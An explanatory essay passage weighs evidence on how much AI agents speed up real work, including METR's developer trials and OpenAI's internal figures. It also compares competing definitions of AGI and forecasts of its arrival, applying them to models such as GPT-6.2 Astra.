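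Suppose a person needs 60 minutes to write a report. If a model writes it in one minute, but the person spends 15 minutes giving instructions and 30 minutes checking the result, using the model saves 14 minutes. The model writes 60 times as fast as the person, but the whole job gets done only about 1.3 times as fast. A model that needed less checking could save far more time even if it wrote no faster.

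METR's time horizons do not describe office work in general either. Gradient Updates' *Where's my ten minute AGI* gives this as probably the main reason why so many tasks of an hour or even ten minutes remain unautomated. For example, people still write emails, even though most take less than an hour. The article also suggests that people may underuse AI, but puts more weight on the systems' limits.

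### Developers with and without AI

A controlled trial avoids some of these problems because chance determines whether people may use AI. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a random selection of the tasks. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they had expected it to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

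The trial showed that early-2025 tools could slow down experts on familiar code, even when the experts felt faster. This is a good reason to distrust surveys in which staff estimate their own gains. It doesn't show that the models could do little, because many of the developers had little experience with the main tool, and for people who know a project well, the time spent checking a tool's work is more likely to outweigh the time it saves.

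METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, estimated that developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

METR regarded these estimates as unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. If AI saves the most time on those tasks, the follow-up understated the benefit. The change from 19% slower to 18% faster is consistent with real progress, but it can't be used to measure the pace of that progress.

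Trials like METR's measure how long individual tasks take, not whether faster programming leads to more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (summarised by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026).

A shortfall like this can occur even if AI is very good at writing code. Suppose coding takes 36% of the work of preparing a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, while testing, design and approval take as long as before. The total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8, or about 77% of what it was, so the team can make 30% more releases. The bottleneck would then be outside the model. But the extra code might also be longer or less useful, which would partly be a limit of the model.

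The lack of extra downloads is harder to explain by slow testing or approval. The additional releases may have offered little that people wanted, or people may simply have had no more time and attention for apps than before.

### More activity than output at OpenAI

OpenAI's figures show a similar shortfall. In an essay on the Noahpinion blog, Naam calculates from them that token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose by only 60%. If tokens alone determined the number of experiments, doubling that number would take more than a thousand times as many tokens.

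Experiments require computing capacity as well as tokens. OpenAI names computing capacity as one limit on progress and expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks. Its own capacity has grown considerably since 2025, so agents may not account for all of the increase in experiments. But a count of experiments doesn't reflect any improvement in their quality, and agents can save time without adding to the count, for example by answering questions or monitoring training runs.

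OpenAI's researchers value the agents highly. The company asked 101 of them what their teams would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their staff and, in a separate question, 30% of their computing capacity. In another poll, reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. These are hypothetical choices by employees of the company that makes the agents, and METR's trial shows how wrong such impressions can be. Still, such near-unanimity would be surprising if the agents were of little use.

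Usage data support the same view. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents reached $2,400 in October, up 62% in a month. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, so the figure measures how much staff use the agents, not what the company earns from them.

People still came up with most of the important ideas. Infobae reports that pre-training researchers attributed all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, they said they had developed some of these ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. One researcher's idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training stages and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named. Staff also complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce poor work that people must check closely.

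None of this contradicts METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has about doubled. Agents can speed up a laboratory by fixing faults and running experiments, even if people choose every research direction. But agents may help one company more than another, and Google's report found no significant overall acceleration.

### Whether success at real work is still rising

Even a large gap between tests and real work doesn't necessarily mean that progress is slowing. If the real horizon were always one thirty-third of the horizon that tests predict, both would double equally fast. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, real work would lag the tests by about 20 months. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth can close such gaps quickly. His more important claim is therefore that the gap is widening. He finds that at 80% success, OpenAI's real horizon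 grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply.

The published success rates allow a rough check. METR's formula from the previous section has two unknowns, so the success rates for two task lengths are enough to fit it. The calculation below treats tasks of two to four hours as 2.8 hours long and those of four to eight hours as 5.7.

| OpenAI's agents, working alone | March 2026 | October 2026 |
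|---|---:|---:|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Fitted 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Fitted 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

In this fit, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's tests, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% values are much less certain because they are far below the two-hour tasks the calculation starts from. But they agree with Naam's finding of slow growth, and the October value happens to match his adjusted 16 minutes.

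Agents have thus become much better at long tasks, while their reliability on short ones has improved much less. This would happen if most remaining failures came from particular kinds of work, such as code for in-house systems, rather than from the length of the task. This gap supports the sceptics' point that usefulness lags behind headline test results, since many employers need dependable work more than occasional success at long tasks.

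OpenAI's evidence doesn't support premise (5), that progress is levelling off. Success at real tasks doubled in seven months for one length of task and nearly tripled for the other. Changes in what researchers delegate may account for part of the rise, but there is no sign that it has stopped. The figures don't show that it has slowed either, because they begin only in 2026 and there is no earlier rate to compare them with. Progress would appear to have levelled off if success on tasks of two to four hours stayed near 46% over several more reports while researchers went on delegating work of about the same difficulty.

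## What counts as advanced AI

OpenAI's agents completed 46% of their two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October 2026. Whether that makes them advanced AI depends on the definition, so nobody can judge claim (6), that advanced AI is not near, without first choosing a threshold. The usual threshold is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. But Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, points out that the term has no universally accepted definition.

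The competing definitions mix six different things:

- breadth, or how many kinds of task a system can do
- level, or how well it does them compared with people
- autonomy, or how far it can work without someone directing it
- learning on the job, or whether it keeps what it picks up after its developers finish training it
- physical skill
- effect on the world, which depends on prices, laws and customers as well as on the system

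A chess program performs at a very high level but has almost no breadth. A chatbot that answers any question but never acts has breadth without autonomy. Two people who disagree about whether AGI is near may just care about different qualities.

### The definitions in their own words

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Whether a system qualifies can depend on how we measure "most". Suppose physical jobs account for 55% of a country's wages and desk jobs for 45%. A system that outperformed humans at every desk job would not qualify if we counted wages, but it might if we counted job titles.

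The value of work also changes. Observatories once paid people to do sums by hand, and nobody earns a living that way now. Work tends to lose its market value once machines can do it, so AI could take over most of the work that was valuable in 2018, when OpenAI wrote the charter, and still not do most of the work that is valuable when that happens. OpenAI now puts less emphasis on the term, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

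In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a grid. One axis is generality. A system is either narrow or general, and general means a "wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive tasks like learning new skills", in the wording reproduced by *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024). The other axis is performance:

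| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Morris and colleagues classified systems only by what they can do, not how they do it, so Searle's and Block's objections do not affect where a system goes in the grid. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) adds that physical skill makes a system more general in their scheme but is not required. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) classifies the Go program AlphaGo as a Virtuoso Narrow AI and general systems of about 2024 as only Emerging AGI.

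A general system reaches a level by performing that well on most tasks, so it can qualify despite doing badly on the rest. A system at the 99th percentile on six tasks out of ten and at the 10th percentile on the other four would qualify as Virtuoso AGI, although nine out of ten skilled adults would beat it at those four tasks. If the threshold applied to every task, the system would not even be Competent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly criticized the choice between "narrow" and "general" as too crude, and proposed five degrees of generality based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are.

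Other definitions are based on AI's effect on the world. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI as AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". His colleague Ajeya Cotra later made this more exact by asking whether AI would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. An increase in growth from 3% to 30% a year would cut the time the economy takes to double from about 23 years to less than three.

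The European Union's AI Act (2024) covers any "general-purpose AI model", meaning one that has significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Such a model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. To give officials a threshold they can apply, the Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A model with 100 billion weights would reach that threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models trained with fewer operations.

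Training compute is easy to measure before anyone has tested a model, but it is only a rough guide to ability. As training methods improve, a model below a compute threshold can match older models above it.

### Ten domains and a score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus co-authored, gives the most detailed definition. It defines AGI as AI that equals or surpasses "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, it uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. The paper divides general intelligence into ten domains worth 10 points each, so 100 points means AGI.

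| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around limited flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
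| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid invented facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Press a key as soon as a signal appears | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points higher. Nearly all the gains came in reading, mathematics, reasoning, sight and hearing. The score for storing new memories stayed at zero, and a system that never improved there could not score more than 90 overall. A straight line through the two scores would reach 100 in early 2029, which is a poor forecast given these differences between domains.

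Adding up the points also lets strength in one domain hide a failure in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead asks for adequate performance in all of them, and compares models using different values of an exponent p. In the usual formula for averages of this kind, s is each domain's score as a fraction of its maximum:

score = (average of s^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57%. With p = 0.5, it scores 49%. As p approaches 0, GPT-5's score also approaches 0 because it scored zero on memory storage. A system that scored 57% in every domain would get 57% for any p. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with 90 points and no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each domain with the total.

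*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a different problem. The psychological theory is fixed, but someone still has to decide how to adapt human tests to machines, how much each domain should count and what conditions to allow for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues also don't state whether a system has to act on its own or only do a task when asked. Two careful graders could therefore give the same model different scores. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes its own list of cognitive abilities, criticizes existing measures for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

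The table below compares the definitions on the six dimensions.

| Definition | Breadth | Level | Autonomy | Learning on the job | Physical skill | Effect on the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most valuable work | Better than people | High | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Indirect, through the value of work |
| Levels of AGI | Wide range of tasks | Five levels | Rated separately | Learning new skills | Optional | None |
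| Ten domains | Ten cognitive domains | Well-educated adult | Not required | Required | Excluded | None |
| Transformative AI | Any | Any | Any | Any | Any | Like the Industrial Revolution |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Wide range of tasks | Level of the most advanced models | Not required | Not required | Not required | Risk of large-scale harm |

### Where sight and hearing come in

Psychologists' classification of broad mental abilities includes visual and auditory processing alongside reasoning and memory, though sceptics often treat recognising speech and images as less than intelligence. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists sixteen broad abilities and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six, including smell, touch and movement but not sight or hearing.

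Recognition itself accounts for few of the points. Transcribing speech is worth 4 out of 100, and GPT-5 got all 4. Visual perception, which includes recognising and captioning images, is also worth 4, and GPT-5 got 2.

Sight and hearing as a whole are worth much more. Their two domains account for 20 points, and working-memory tasks with sounds and images add another 8. GPT-5 got 12 of these 28 points (43%), compared with 45 of the remaining 72 (about 63%). Critics are therefore right that a perfect dictation program has only a small part of general ability. But hearing also includes judging rhythm and remembering voices, and seeing includes rotating a shape in the mind. GPT-5 still did worse on these tasks than on reading and mathematics.

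### Three systems, five definitions

The next table applies the definitions to a speech recogniser that never makes a mistake, to AlphaFold and to GPT-6.2 Astra. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Two of its makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

| Definition | Flawless speech recogniser | AlphaFold | GPT-6.2 Astra |
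|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | No | No | Probably not yet |
| Levels of AGI | Superhuman Narrow AI | Superhuman Narrow AI | Emerging AGI, arguably Competent |
| Ten domains | About 4 points | 0 points | No published score |
| Transformative AI | No | Not so far | Not so far |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | No | No | Almost certainly |

The first two systems fail almost every test because they lack breadth, although one of them contributed to a Nobel Prize. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give a model trained only to transcribe speech as an example of one that is not general-purpose.

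Of the charter's two conditions, Astra comes closer to being highly autonomous than to outperforming people at most valuable work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* concludes that GPT-6 Astra, the September version, went further towards autonomy than any earlier OpenAI model. That version scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate workflows with many steps. These scores don't directly compare Astra with people, but together with the failures in OpenAI's own research work, they make it hard to argue that Astra meets the charter's definition.

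GPT-6.2 Astra's place among the Levels of AGI depends on which tasks one counts. TheZvi reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what a user wanted. In many jobs, a skilled adult who needed this much supervision would rank below the 50th percentile, even with a gift for mathematics.

The website of Hendrycks and colleagues gives scores on the ten domains only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. A later model would presumably score higher, especially for reasoning and sight. Memory storage is the hard domain to grade, because Astra's harness can keep notes and summaries of earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", because the workarounds use a system's strengths to make up for a weakness, and they doubt that long contexts can replace memory over days or weeks.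 Someone who judges by behaviour could reply that a person who looks up an address in a diary also remembers it. Whether such notes count as memory could alone change the score by up to 10 points.

The European threshold is the easiest to apply. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained the September version of Astra on more than 100,000 graphics chips. If each chip managed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a modest assumption, the run would have passed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about three days.

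Advanced AI is already in use under the European definition, so (6) is false. It has probably not arrived under the charter's definition or the one based on ten domains, and (6) is then a forecast about how soon the remaining gaps will close. Transformative AI is a separate case, because even a system able to transform the economy would need time to spread.

### Whether AGI arrived in 2026

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* in February that AI has already reached human-level intelligence. No person is good at everything, they reasoned, so general intelligence can't require excellence everywhere. In their view, it also doesn't require perfection, a body or a human-like mind. It requires breadth with enough depth, and they argued that current language models have both. Their evidence included a 2025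 Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. They also argued that we infer other people's intelligence from what they do and should treat machines the same way.

Someone who uses the ten-domain definition can accept all of this evidence and still say no, because GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories. A possible answer from Chen and his co-authors is that people who lose the ability to form new memories after a brain injury are still considered intelligent. But these people usually cannot hold most jobs without help, so lasting memory may matter more for OpenAI's definition, which is about work, than for a definition of intelligence.

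Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, used a much lower threshold. In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI would be able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. "I think it's now," Huang answered, adding that Fridman had not said the company must last. He also put the odds that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia at "zero percent" (Jacobs, 2026, *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*). His claim was about a briefly successful app, so it could be true even if AI cannot do most jobs.

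On 6 September, three days after GPT-6 Astra's release, Huang wrote that AGI had arrived, this time without defining it. He also promised 400,000 more graphics chips, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution on the same day.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more guarded. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that in the spring he had put himself at "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI. By AGI he meant AI that could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, though still unevenly. At Astra's launch he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

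Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said that it no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft. The two companies had reportedly considered a definition based on $100 billion in profit, which Hendrycks and colleagues reject because a narrow product such as the iPhone can also earn billions. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes Brockman's answer as a sign that AGI has become a marketing term. Only days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had apparently also called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*).

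Marcus objected that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition, and Fortune (2026) reports that Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang does have one, since Nvidia sells AI chips. His word therefore deserves less weight, though the incentive doesn't show that he is wrong.

*Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) gives Marcus's 2022 definition of AGI as a flexible and general intelligence whose "resourcefulness and reliability" equal or exceed those of people. The important word for him is probably "reliability". A model that usually succeeds but sometimes makes an absurd mistake would fail this definition even with an excellent average score. ARC Prize agreed with him that success in its tidy games does not prove AGI.

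Marcus's ten-point test is harder to defend. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports his view that Astra meets only one or two of the points. According to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, the points are tasks from a bet he made in 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Most adults can do some of them, such as following the plot of a new film. Others are writing Pulitzer-worthy books and making Nobel-worthy discoveries. Forrester reasonably complains that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. A well-educated adult, the standard in the definition that Marcus helped write, would fail them too.

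But Astra probably falls short of the ten-domain definition too, so Marcus does not need the harder tasks to make his case. Forrester reaches the opposite verdict only because the first stage in its definition, published in August 2025, is undemanding. "Competent" AGI has to work under close supervision in a specific domain, build tools, notice gaps in its own knowledge and clarify its goals with people. Forrester thinks Astra just passes, although Astra loses whatever it learns when the session ends. Forrester was right to set its criteria in advance, but many people would not describe a system as general if it works in a single domain under close supervision.

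Much of this dispute is about what "AGI" means. Huang and Marcus could agree on everything Astra has done and still disagree about whether to call it AGI. But some of it is about facts researchers could check, such as how often Astra fails at ordinary work and whether it can still use what it learned a month earlier.

### How definitions move forecasts

Forecasters have to define exactly what counts as advanced AI, and their predicted dates for it differ by more than twenty years. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, has separate questions for a weaker and a stronger form of general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. The Metaculus forecasts are from July 2026, and the FRI forecasts are from April and May.

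| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes a typed Turing test, resolves 90% of a set of ambiguous sentences, reaches the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics and explores every room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after limited practice | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | One system passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, assembles a complicated model car, averages 90% on MMLU with at least 75% in every subject, and solves 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | October 2032 |
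| FRI, superforecasters | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| FRI, experts | The same | 2050 |

The two Metaculus dates come from similar groups of people, so most of the four-year difference between them probably reflects the criteria. The criteria for the later date include assembling a model car, which requires robotic skill. Leading models already average more than 90% on MMLU, so the later date is partly a forecast about robotics. Under its criteria, a system that could do every desk job would not count until it, or something it controlled, could assemble the car.

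Dates like these also depend on whether anyone runs the test. The criteria for weakly general AI refer to the Loebner Prize, a Turing test contest that no longer takes place. A model might be able to pass long before somebody organises a suitable replacement.

FRI's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so forecasts without that assumption would be later. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI existed. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and whose median date is 2050 if it does, gives it only about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050.

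The word "every" in FRI's criterion probably explains much of the delay. If AI outperformed leading professionals in 190 of 200 mainly non-physical occupations, it would satisfy OpenAI's charter, provided those jobs made up most of the valuable work, but it would not satisfy FRI's criterion. The definition can't explain the whole gap between 2032 and 2050, though, because the two organisations asked different people, and FRI's experts may expect slower progress.

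People can therefore cite FRI to argue that advanced AI is decades away or Metaculus to argue that it is two years away, and neither forecast refutes the other.

### Mattering without being general

Karnofsky noted in 2016 that AI could be transformative even if it lacked many human abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about danger, listing several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. These include AI that can design a pathogen that could cause a pandemic and AI that can carry out complex cyberattacks on power grids or banks. AI could do either without being able to follow a film or remember last week's conversation.

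OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. During testing, according to Business Standard, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, an engine in Google's browser. OpenAI restricted access to the model's strongest cyber abilities without having to settle whether Astra was AGI.

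Another example is AI that could do all AI research and development without people, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "recursive AI". It would need a wide range of abilities, since research involves writing, planning and judging results as well as programming, but it would not need a musical ear or the ability to solve mazes. If it made each generation of AI better at producing the next, it could lead to systems that meet every definition of AGI, even if it did not meet the ten-domain definition itself.

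General ability does not guarantee a large effect. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* compares AI with earlier technologies that changed whole societies. Such a technology has to keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to inventions that build on it. A general system might have little effect if it cost more than the people it could replace or needed constant checking. AlphaFold has been very useful to biologists, but it has not made the world economy grow noticeably faster.
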